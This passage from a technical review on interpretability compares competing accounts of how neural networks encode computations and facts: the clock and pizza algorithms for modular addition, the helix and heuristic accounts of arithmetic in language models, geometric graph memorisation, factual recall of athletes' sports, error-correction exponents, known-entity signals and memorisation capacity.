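The table lists the conditions under which each code appeared. The last column shows whether the researchers varied the condition. Where they did not, differences between the studies' tasks or training methods could also explain the code.

| Condition | Code | Source | Tested by intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few active inputs, AND of all pairs | Dense two-valued weights, which gave way to other solutions from about ten active inputs | Newgas | Yes |
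| Number of neurons, AND of all pairs | The same dense code at almost every size | Newgas | Yes |
| Weight decay, AND of all pairs | Dense weights instead of sparse ones | Newgas | No |
| Correlated features | Overlaps that follow the correlations | Prieto and colleagues | Partly: they changed the pattern of correlations in artificial data |
| Narrow bottleneck, correlated features | Linear superposition, replaced by opposite pairs and then perpendicular directions as width increased | Prieto and colleagues | Yes |
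| Weight decay, word data | Clusters of related words over a wider range of sizes | Prieto and colleagues | Yes |
| Output: which inputs are active | Binary codewords | Gibson | No |
| Output: the value of a logical formula | Shared codes for the inputs of each clause | Adler, Alistarh and Shavit | No |
| Output: the relative position of two cities | Two coordinates for each city | Prieto and colleagues | No: they tested that the network uses the coordinates, not what led it to learn them |

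## Different algorithms for the same task in addition and in memorised graphs

Other tasks besides name recognition have more than one working solution. Researchers have described two ways for a small network to add numbers on a circle, two ways language models might add ordinary numbers, and two ways to memorise a graph. In trained networks, unlike in the hand-built name networks, two descriptions may turn out to refer to the same mechanism.

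### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock face, p is 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on this task with p = 59 and described two algorithms. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, processes a sequence of items, here the two numbers. Its attention layers move information between these items in amounts that usually depend on the input.

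Both algorithms begin by spacing the numbers evenly around a circle. With p = 12, the number 1 is at 30 degrees, 2 is at 60 degrees, and so on. This encoding is low-dimensional because two coordinates are enough to give a number's position.

The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles. For 1 + 2 it gets 30 + 60 = 90 degrees, the position of 3. For 10 + 5 it gets 300 + 150 = 450 degrees, which is also the position of 3. But the network works with coordinates instead of angles, so it has to use identities such as

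cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

These multiply one input by the other. Attention can do this, because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 1 and 2 lies at 45 degrees, 0.97 from the centre of a circle with radius 1. The midpoint between 10 and 5 lies at 225 degrees, 0.26 from the centre. These midpoints are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides of it. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on this line, and each of the other sums has its own line, so the lines divide the disc into slices like a pizza.

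The network then has to identify the line while ignoring the side. Doubling the angle achieves this, since 2 × 45 and 2 × 225 degrees both lead to the position of 3. For a midpoint (x, y), absolute values give a good approximation:

u = |x| − |y|

v = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

The midpoint for 1 + 2 is (0.68, 0.68), which gives (u, v) = (0, 0.97). The midpoint for 10 + 5 is (−0.18, −0.18), which gives (0, 0.26). Both results point to 90 degrees. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, so the pizza algorithm doesn't need to multiply its inputs.

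The pizza algorithm's weakness is that the result gets shorter as the two numbers move apart on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so it can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With p = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8 percent. With three circles it was 91.4 percent, while a clock network with three circles reached 100 percent.

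### Measures that separate the clock from the pizza

Zhong and colleagues first compared two networks: a standard transformer and one with constant attention, which always combines the two numbers in the same way. They used two measures:

- Distance irrelevance is high if the score of the correct answer does not depend on the difference between the two inputs. It was 0.85 for the standard network, as the clock algorithm predicts, and 0.17 for the constant-attention network.
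- Gradient symmetricity is high if a small change to either input's vector has the same effect on an output. This is true if the network averages the vectors, but generally not if it multiplies them. It was 33 percent for the standard network and 99 percent for the one with constant attention.

They also isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and compared its scores with the formula for each algorithm. The pizza formula explained more than 99 percent of the variance and the clock formula about 75 percent.

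The second figure is this high for the wrong formula because the pizza's scores are the clock's scores multiplied by one extra factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Even if a network followed the pizza formula perfectly, the clock formula would explain 8/π², or 81 percent, of the variance in its scores. An investigator who tested only the clock formula could easily mistake a pizza network for a slightly noisy clock.

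### What shifts a network from one to the other

Zhong and colleagues mixed constant and standard attention in different proportions to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the pizza algorithm, and those with mostly standard attention learned the clock. In wider networks, the change from pizza to clock occurred at a higher proportion of standard attention. They suggest that extra width helps the other layers more than it helps attention.

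However, the architecture does not fully determine the algorithm. It took several tries, but a network with entirely standard attention and a width of 1,024, eight times the usual width, also learned the pizza algorithm. In another network with standard attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually disappeared.

Some networks may run both algorithms. The measures change gradually between the two extremes, and Zhong and colleagues infer that some circles in a network could work as clocks and others as pizzas. They did not reverse-engineer such a network, so the evidence is weaker than for the hybrid that Rick and Kyle found in name recognition. There is better evidence that networks run several copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel, since removing circles lowers accuracy on predictable pairs of numbers.

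The two algorithms also cover only a minority of the trained networks. Among the transformers that solved the task, 34 percent of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Others placed the numbers on a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left analysing them to future work.

### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

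Two later papers argue that the differences are smaller than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both algorithms as versions of one general strategy, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that you can identify any whole number from 0 to 11 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. If the remainders are 0 and 3, for example, the number must be 3.

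The number 59 is prime, so it cannot be split up this way. But each circle gives high scores to the answers near the correct one on that circle, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them. With one circle, the clock formula gives the correct answer a score of 1 and its nearest competitors 0.994. With the three main circles of Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, the same formula would give 3 to the correct answer and at most 1.94 to any other. McCracken and colleagues prove that on the order of log p randomly chosen circles are enough for a good margin. The number of circles grew at about this rate in their trained transformers, and in networks without attention that learned a vector for each number or had more than one hidden layer. Networks without attention that had neither feature used about p/2 circles, nearly all the possible ones.

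At this level of description, the clock and the pizza can still be different ways to carry out the same strategy. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that trained networks do not learn the clock at all. Their argument starts from an approximate formula for what a neuron in the first hidden layer receives before ReLU:

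cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ)

Here θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two inputs, and φ and ψ are constants that belong to the neuron. If φ and ψ are equal, the formula becomes

(cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, so all such neurons on one circle depend only on the midpoint. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the neurons together preserve all four coordinates of the two inputs. Neither case produces the clock's sum of angles.

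Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analysed a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variance in a group of neurons that shared a circle, and the inputs formed the pizza's disc. They then trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. If φ and ψ are equal, each neuron should respond most to pairs of equal numbers. The results for standard and constant attention were very similar, with a statistical distance of 0.02 to 0.03. Networks that received the two input vectors side by side, instead of combined, were at a distance of at least 0.17 from both.

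This is strong evidence that the first hidden layer mostly uses the pizza algorithm in both kinds of transformer, but the two are not shown to be identical, and the small difference between them is statistically significant. On gradient symmetricity the distance between them was 0.77, which the researchers classify as very strong. They also found that a few neurons in standard transformers respond directly to the sum of the inputs, which suggests that attention carries out part of the clock algorithm. The two papers share five authors, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

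Their results also leave more than one encoding. The networks that received the vectors side by side kept all four coordinates, while the transformers mostly kept two. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat these as the same algorithm, because adding the four coordinates in pairs gives the pizza algorithm's two, but the networks still differ in how many dimensions the layer uses.

### One algorithm in different numbers of neurons

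Networks can also use the same algorithm but spread it over different numbers of neurons. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on modular addition with p = 31 and 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. They varied how training calculates and applies each weight's update. According to their checks, every version that learned the task used the same periodic computation, and none used the alternative that Zhong and colleagues had reported.

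To count the neurons that take part, they measured the size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated

(Σⱼ aⱼ)² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

This count is 256 if all neurons have equally large weights and 1 if only one neuron has any. Standard training gave an average of 154. The researchers then rescaled each neuron's training signal to the same size without changing its direction. The count rose to 254, while accuracy on new pairs fell only from 99.8 to 97.6 percent.

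Under standard training, weight decay shrinks neurons that receive a weak signal until they have almost no effect. The number of active neurons therefore depends on the training method and is poor evidence of which algorithm a network uses. The number still matters in practice, because the networks that used nearly all their neurons tolerated random deletions better, and those with many unused neurons later learned subtraction about twice as fast.

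### How language models add

Ordinary addition has no fixed modulus p, but language models seem to use circles for it too. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have six to eight billion parameters. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the models answered between 77 and 98 percent correctly.

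They found that the vectors for numbers lie close to a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles on which the numbers repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. On the circle of 10, 37 is at the position of 7 and 25 is at the position of 5. Adding their angles gives the position of 2, the last digit of their sum, 62. On the circle of 100, the same procedure gives the position of 62 itself, but neighbouring numbers are so close together that a small error could turn 62 into 61 or 63, which the circle of 10 can correct.

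To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced internal vectors during a calculation. They ran a model on a sum with a different first number, then inserted the vector for the original number and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. In GPT-J, the real vector raised it by 8.34 and the fitted helix by 7.21, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no relevant effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

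In their account, attention in GPT-J copies the two helices to the last position of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into the answer. They call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. Their evidence for a helix for the sum was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama3 models. They examined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and described the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics", in which each important neuron follows a simple rule and raises the scores of many possible answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the result is between 150 and 180. If a second neuron supported all results that end in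 8, and a third supported those between 140 and 165, only 158 would have support from all three. This resembles the additive method for names, in which shared neurons also identify an item through their combined support.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent of the neurons in each layer, were enough for Llama3-8B to calculate correctly. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91 percent of these neurons to at least one type of rule, such as rules based on a range of results or on a remainder.

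The two studies tested their accounts with different interventions:

| Study | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Replace the first number's vector with a fitted helix | 86 percent of the effect of the real vector |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Replace the inputs of important neurons with fitted periodic formulas | About 75 percent of the performance with the real inputs |
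| Nikankin and colleagues | Keep the important layers and attention heads, and replace all others with their average activations | 96 percent of the model's performance |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Switch off all neurons that follow one rule | Accuracy on matching prompts falls by 29 points on average, from 95 percent |

The 96 percent cannot be compared with the 75 percent. The 96 percent shows that Nikankin and colleagues found the parts of the model that matter, but not that they described those parts correctly. Replacing neurons' inputs with a formula tests a description more directly. But the formula has 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron, enough to imitate many simple rules, so its success doesn't rule out a bag of heuristics.

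### Whether the two accounts of addition conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the helix describes how the model represents numbers, while the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them. A neuron that supports every result ending in 8 follows a heuristic, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, so a formula based on the circle of 10 fits it well. Both accounts predict that switching off such neurons would mainly cause errors in the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues themselves regard periodic features as part of a more complex mechanism.

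The two accounts differ on whether the neurons carry out one general procedure. If the model rotates one helix by the angle of the other, the same operation should work for all pairs of numbers. If it relies on separate rules, they may cover some sums better than others, and accuracy should vary accordingly. Nikankin and colleagues found some evidence of this. The heuristic neurons supported the correct answer slightly less on sums the model got wrong than on those it got right, although more of these neurons were involved in the wrong sums. But an imprecise rotation could cause similar errors.

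Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that a model could combine the clock with other methods. Their helix was less successful for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, where it preserved less of the useful information than a general-purpose compression of the vectors with the same number of dimensions. An account based on addition therefore may not extend to all arithmetic.

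### Memorising a graph as a list or as a map

A network can also memorise facts in more than one way. For example, it might have to memorise the nine connections in a graph with a centre R and three arms. Each arm is a chain of three points. The first is a1, a2, a3, the second is b1, b2, b3, and the third is c1, c2, c3.

In associative storage, each point has an arbitrary vector, so the vectors for b1 and b3 are unrelated, and the weights store each connection separately, like entries in a list. In geometric storage, the positions of the points reflect the structure of the whole graph. For example, we can put R at (0, 0), point the arms 120 degrees apart, and space neighbours 1 apart. All other pairs are then at least 1.73 apart, so a network can recover the nine connections by checking which points are closer than 1.5.

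Both methods work equally well for checking whether b1 is connected to b2, but they differ when the network has to find a path. Suppose it starts at R and has to choose the first step towards b3. With associative storage, it has to trace the connections back from b3 to b2, then to b1, then to R. Each lookup depends on the previous one, and longer arms need more lookups. With geometric storage, it can multiply the coordinates of b3 by those of each neighbour of R and add the products. This gives 3 for b1 and −1.5 for a1 and c1, so a single comparison finds the right step, however long the arm is.

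Geometric storage therefore makes path-finding easier, but it has no obvious advantage for a network that only has to memorise connections. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) nevertheless reports that sequence models form geometric representations when they memorise isolated facts, even where associative storage is possible, equally compact and easier for training to find. The paper calls this the memorisation puzzle.

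Correlations like those behind Prieto and colleagues' circle of months cannot explain it, because the memorised facts had no such statistical redundancy. Their map of American cities, which also arose without correlations, is a closer parallel. But the answers in that task were compass directions, which a network can calculate easily from coordinates, whereas a list of connections contains no positions.

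The paper considers other explanations, such as that training favours flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights matter less, or representations with fewer dimensions. It also describes the known effects of having several layers as unlikely to explain the result. Why training produces the map is still unknown, so it is hard to predict which other tasks would have the same outcome.

### When two labels describe one mechanism

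The safest way to tell whether two descriptions refer to different mechanisms is to find an experiment for which they predict different results. List and map storage do, since changing the entry for one connection in a list leaves the other answers the same, while moving b1 on the map changes its distances to all other points. The clock and the pizza also differ in principle, because only the pizza's scores depend on the distance between the inputs. But when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied Zhong and colleagues' two measures to many networks, neither measure always separated the two architectures.

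Research on the helix and the heuristics still lacks an experiment that isolates how a model gets from two numbers to their sum. The result might differ between models, since the evidence for the helix already does. Finding one mechanism in a model does not rule out others, and Zhong and colleagues' results show that changing a network's width or attention can change which mechanism training produces. An investigator therefore needs to test the particular network in question and specify whether a claimed difference is in the procedure, the representation or only the number of neurons.

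## How language models store and recognise facts

Researchers have not yet traced, neuron by neuron, how a language model recognises a name such as Michael Jordan. They know roughly which layers recognise the name, and their experiments have ruled out some simple explanations. They infer most claims about the encoding from indirect evidence, such as how many facts a model can recall or how it responds when they alter its activations.

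### More facts than neurons

Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on the compressed-computation studies, argues that most memorisation in language models is probably computation in superposition. He starts from the fact that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, can complete sentences about Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and other people named Michael. The vector for "Michael" can't hold all these facts at once. Heimersheim estimates that it has room for about 30 to 100 features at a time, based on sparse autoencoders, which are tools that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

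The model therefore has to look up facts when the context calls for them. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it has to compute an AND of three features, "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport". Most researchers attribute such lookups to the MLP layers, which contain the transformer's neurons. If the model can recall more facts than it has neurons, these layers must compute more ANDs than they have neurons. Neel Nanda, who led a study of factual recall at Google DeepMind, agreed and called this a key theme of the study.

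The premise is plausible, although it rests on estimates. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, and Nanda's team would guess that it has memorised more facts than that. If so, the model cannot use a separate neuron for each fact. But this leaves several alternatives to computing one AND per fact in superposition:

- Some facts don't require an AND. If "Duncan" appears in the training text only as part of "Tim Duncan", the model can associate basketball with the last name alone. It needs an AND only if people share names, or if it has to tell real people from invented ones.
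- Many facts have the same answer. One neuron could respond to hundreds of baseball players if earlier layers gave each player a suitable vector.
- A low-dimensional encoding can store many items in a few neurons with precise weights. Vardi and colleagues' memorising network is only twelve neurons wide.

GPT-3 also has 175 billion parameters in which to store facts, about 37,000 per neuron. Heimersheim's count therefore rules out a purely local encoding but does not show which compact encoding GPT-3 uses instead.

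### From a name to a sport

The study that Nanda led, *Fact Finding* (2023), is still one of the most detailed attempts to reverse-engineer a stored fact. The Google DeepMind team chose a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. For athletes whose first and last names are one token each (a token is a word or part of a word), they found the following route:

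1. Attention in the first two layers, numbered 0 and 1, brings the first name to the position of the last name. The vector at "Jordan" then contains roughly the sum of a vector for "Michael" and a vector for "Jordan".
2. MLP layers 2 to 6 transform this sum. After layer 6, a linear readout can recover the sport.
3. Attention in later layers copies the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

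The researchers could discard nearly everything in the early layers except the five MLP layers. With the summed names as input and a linear readout at the end, these layers identified the sport for 86 percent of a filtered set of athletes.

This route changes one detail of Heimersheim's argument. A language model reads from left to right, so the neurons at "Jordan" cannot depend on whether the prompt later asks about a sport. They can compute "Michael" AND "Jordan", but the third condition has to come in later. Some later attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, extract an athlete's sport even when the prompt asks for something else. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) conclude in *Summing Up The Facts* that factual recall combines several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up on the correct answer. The model therefore does not need a separate three-way AND for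 every fact.

### Testing the additive method in Pythia

The simplest hypothesis that the Google DeepMind team tested closely resembles the additive method from the hand-built name network. It assumes that many neurons in MLP layers 2 to 6 work independently, each detecting the full names of some athletes directly from the two name vectors and then contributing everything the model has stored about them. The team's experiments contradicted three predictions of this hypothesis.

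If the neurons work independently, the later MLP layers should not need the output of the earlier ones. The researchers tested this by replacing the signal from one MLP layer to another with its average. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they replaced signals from layer 2. On its own, this is weak evidence against independence, because layer 2 might only rescale the names in a way that later layers depend on.

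The hypothesis also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, then switched off neurons one at a time and measured the effect on each fact. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year he entered the professional league and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

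The most informative experiment measured where the AND takes place. For any quantity in the network, the team compared its average values for four kinds of name:

(Michael Jordan) − (Michael with another last name) − (another first name with Jordan) + (neither name)

The result is 0 if each name only adds its own contribution, and 1 if the quantity is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 otherwise. The team calculated this result before and after each neuron's non-linear function, for the neurons that most directly affect the answer. In the median case, the non-linear function contributed only about 23 percent of the total. Most of the AND was already present in the neuron's input, so earlier neurons must have computed it.

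These results rule out a single layer of independent votes, like the one in the six-neuron name network, but not shared codewords spread over several layers, with each layer refining the previous layer's result.

### Hashing and lookup

The team's second hypothesis, called hash and lookup, is that early layers "hash" each full name, turning it into a vector nearly perpendicular to those of all other names, even names that share a part with it. Later layers would then look up the facts that belong to this vector.

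In the eight-athlete task, a single neuron that adds up the names cannot respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Hashing would remove this obstacle by giving each full name its own direction, so that a neuron could respond to the two athletes but not to the wrong combinations.

The strict version of this hypothesis also failed. If the early layers only hashed, a probe trained on their activations should predict new athletes' sports no better than chance. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a clear increase between layers 4 and 5. Hashing should also work the same way on real and invented names, but the MLP layers produced larger outputs for names the model had learned.

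The researchers think a looser version, in which hashing and lookup overlap in the same layers, may still be correct. In a purely additive representation, the vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same sum as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The outputs of most MLP layers were 60 to 70 percent of the way from this pattern to having no additive structure. The researchers found the looser version very hard to confirm or refute.

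They also found one neuron in layer 5 that responds more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes. For a randomly chosen baseball player and another random athlete, the neuron's output is higher for the baseball player about 89 percent of the time. When they replaced its output with the average, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron isn't specific to one athlete or even to baseball, since it also responds to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in the heading "External links". It seems partly to amplify information from earlier layers.

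The team stopped after six to seven months of full-time work and recommended treating the early layers as a black box that turns names into useful vectors. They suspected that a lookup table of arbitrary facts may have no simpler internal structure. They also acknowledged that the task alone did not force neurons to share facts, because the five layers contain about 50,000 neurons and the study examined only 1,500 facts, though they expected the whole model to know more than 50,000.

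Later work has not filled this gap. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and constructed MLPs that store a chosen set of facts. They write that it is still unclear how language models store facts.

### A test for error correction

Researchers can also test a general prediction of the theory without tracing any particular fact. According to Hänni and colleagues, a deep network that computes in superposition needs error correction, so it should be more sensitive to a change along one feature's direction than to a change spread over several features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

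They used the fact that small changes to a model's activations have almost no effect on later layers, while larger changes do. The range of changes with little effect is called an activation plateau. The main experiment, on Gemma-2-9B, measured where this plateau ends:

1. The model reads a five-token piece of web text, and the researchers take the activation vector at the last token in layer 2.
2. They rotate this vector towards a chosen direction by a gradually increasing angle, keeping its length constant.
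3. The model continues from the rotated vector, and they measure how far the activations in the second-to-last layer have moved.
4. They record the angle at which the median movement over 30 texts crosses a threshold. The threshold is half the largest movement that both directions in a pair can produce on their own.
5. They repeat this for mixtures of the two directions.

Each mixture changes the activations by some amount along both directions. Let a and b be these two amounts, each divided by the amount that reaches the threshold on its own. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the formula

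aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

to the points where the mixtures reached the threshold. The exponent p shows whether mixtures are less effective than single directions.

For example, suppose a change of size 1 towards either "wealth" or "gender" reaches the threshold. An equal mixture of size 1 has a component of 0.71 along each direction. If p is 2, 0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1, so the mixture also reaches the threshold, and only the size of the change matters. If p is 2.42, the sum is about 0.86, and the mixture has to be 6 percent larger to reach the threshold. If p were infinite, one component would have to reach 1 on its own, so the mixture would have to be 41 percent larger.

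The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. The last column shows how much larger an equal mixture must be at the average exponent if both directions are equally sensitive.

| Directions | How the researchers chose them | Average p | 95% confidence interval | Extra size of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
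| Sparse autoencoder | The most active directions in a learned dictionary | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | A search for directions with a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
| Random difference | Average difference between texts paired at random | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 1% |
| Principal components | The directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1% |
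| Random | Chosen without reference to the model's activations | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 1% |

The random differences are the most useful control, because the researchers built them the same way as the contrastive directions but without a shared concept. The contrastive result is the most reliable. It also held in five more models from different families, and its average stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold or the type of text. The evidence from MELBO is weaker, because its interval almost reaches 2.

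### What an exponent above 2 means

An exponent of 2 would not allow the kind of error correction that the theory requires. Suppose a model's response to a change depends on the sum of the change's squared components along the feature directions, each multiplied by a sensitivity. If two perpendicular features have sensitivities of 4 and 1, an equal mixture of them gives (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, so the model responds more to the mixture than to the weaker feature. If the sensitivities are equal, the model responds equally to all directions in the plane of the two features. A sum of squares also has at most as many independent sensitivities as the space has dimensions, so it cannot favour a much larger set of features over all other directions. Exponents above 2 remove this restriction.

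The measured exponents may underestimate the true effect, because the tested directions only approximate the model's features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. They also tested a small artificial network designed to remove noise, whose features they knew. Its exponents were between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. Similar errors in the estimated directions could have lowered the exponents measured in language models, but the artificial network is too different from a language model to give a reliable correction.

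The plateaus may instead reflect a general robustness that training produces for some other reason. A model might also push unusual activations back towards the region where normal activations lie, without treating features individually. In preliminary experiments, the researchers searched for directions with high exponents and found some that did not behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 seems necessary for a feature direction but not sufficient.

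The experiment also doesn't show that the model has more features than dimensions. It used 33 contrastive directions, far fewer than the thousands of dimensions in the model's vectors. A network with perpendicular features could also favour single features over mixtures if it rounded each feature separately. The result supports a prediction of computation in superposition. But the directions represent languages, programming languages and general properties such as tense and sentiment, so it provides little evidence about how a model stores facts about individual people, such as Michael Jordan's sport.

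### Signals for known and unknown names

Researchers have more direct evidence that language models represent whether they recognise a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They used sparse autoencoders to look for directions that were active for one group but not the other.

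Some directions made this distinction for all four types. The directions that did this best were in the middle layers, and the same method found similar directions in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, one direction was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", and another was active for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the altered title "20 Angry Men".

The researchers then changed these signals in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they strengthened the "unknown" direction, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown items, and it could even refuse one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction made refusals slightly less common, and in one example the model invented an answer about a player who does not exist.

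These interventions were large, about twice the length of the original activation vector, so they may have caused effects that the signals do not normally have. Ferrando and colleagues obtained more convincing evidence by changing the weights so that no layer could write to the "unknown" direction. Refusals fell sharply, which indicates that the model normally uses this direction when it refuses.

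The signals also affect recall. Some attention heads that extract facts attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" direction reduced attention to names, even known ones, while strengthening the "known" direction increased it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the circuit makes the model more likely to say that it cannot answer. Features for known names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress this default. The circuit may also explain some false answers. The paper gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model lacks the requested fact.

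### Comparing these signals with the subtractive method

The "unknown" direction resembles the subtractive name network, whose two neurons are active only when a first and last name do not match. In both cases, a signal counts against recognition without identifying a person. But a model can produce such a signal with any encoding, since even the additive name network reduces its six neurons to a single number, the count of votes. To show that a model uses the subtractive method, researchers would have to find contributions from the two names that cancel when the names belong together.

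Some of the evidence fits the additive method better. The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku is closer to the additive network, which rejects a name unless enough neurons add support for it. Pythia's MLP layers also produce larger outputs for known names, which counts against a purely subtractive code. But those layers also add facts about the people they recognise, which could account for the larger outputs, and some neurons could still work subtractively.

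The model must also keep more than a signal for whether a name is known, since it goes on to name the right sport. A small experiment, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, suggests that separate features carry identity information. Doubling the strength of features specific to Michael Jordan in a prompt about the fictional Michael Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4 to 12.5 percent and made it the model's top answer. The result covers only one invented person and the probability is modest, but a general "known" signal would not explain why the answer was basketball.

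Recognising a name is also different from deciding whether to answer. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the representation of whether a question has an answer is separate from the model's tendency to abstain. A refusal therefore doesn't directly measure whether the model recognised the name.

### Storage capacity and the precision of weights

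Other research measures how much information a model can memorise. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts about people so that they could calculate exactly how much there was to learn. With enough repetition, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns that could help predict new ones. They measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The two studies used different data and defined memorisation differently, so the difference between their figures does not indicate a change in encoding.

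Capacity per parameter measures how much information the weights hold, not how they encode it, so neither figure identifies the encoding. Different encodings can take up the same number of bits, as the additive and subtractive networks for 64 names do.

The precision the weights need is more informative. Suppose we round the subtractive network's 64 scores to 16 levels, which takes four bits instead of six. Groups of four athletes would then share a score, so the network would accept each first name with three wrong last names as well as the right one, making 192 wrong combinations in total. The additive network's weights need only one bit each, so rounding them to four bits would not affect it.

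Allen-Zhu and Li made a related change to language models, rounding the weights after training. The models kept their capacity of about 2 bits per parameter with eight bits per weight, but it fell to about 0.7 with four. Morris and colleagues compared models trained with 16-bit and 32-bit weights and found capacities of about 3.5 and 3.8 bits per parameter, so doubling the precision increased capacity by less than a tenth.

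These results make it unlikely that language models pack long lists of facts into the digits of individual weights, as Vardi and colleagues' network does. Such a network would lose most of its facts with eight-bit weights and should benefit much more from 32-bit weights. But an eight-bit weight can take 256 different values, which is enough for a subtractive code with many scores.

We can't identify the code from the loss at four bits either. We would expect that loss from a code that depends on fine differences between scores, but a network with shared codewords could also lose facts this way, because rounding changes many weights at once and the errors can add up within a layer and grow from one layer to the next. The pattern of mistakes would be better evidence than the total loss. A low-dimensional code should start to confuse items with neighbouring scores, while an additive code should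 confuse items whose codewords share many neurons.

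## Tests that tell the encodings apart

An experiment can separate two encodings only if they predict different results for it. Finding such experiments and interpreting them takes four steps:

1. Write down each candidate as a network that someone could build. "The model stores names in superposition" is too vague to predict anything, but a list of codewords with a threshold gives an exact output for every input.
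2. Calculate what each candidate predicts for a range of measurements and interventions, and keep those where the predictions differ.
3. Carry them out on the real network.
4. Check how much of the network's behaviour the best candidate accounts for, including behaviour that played no part in choosing it.

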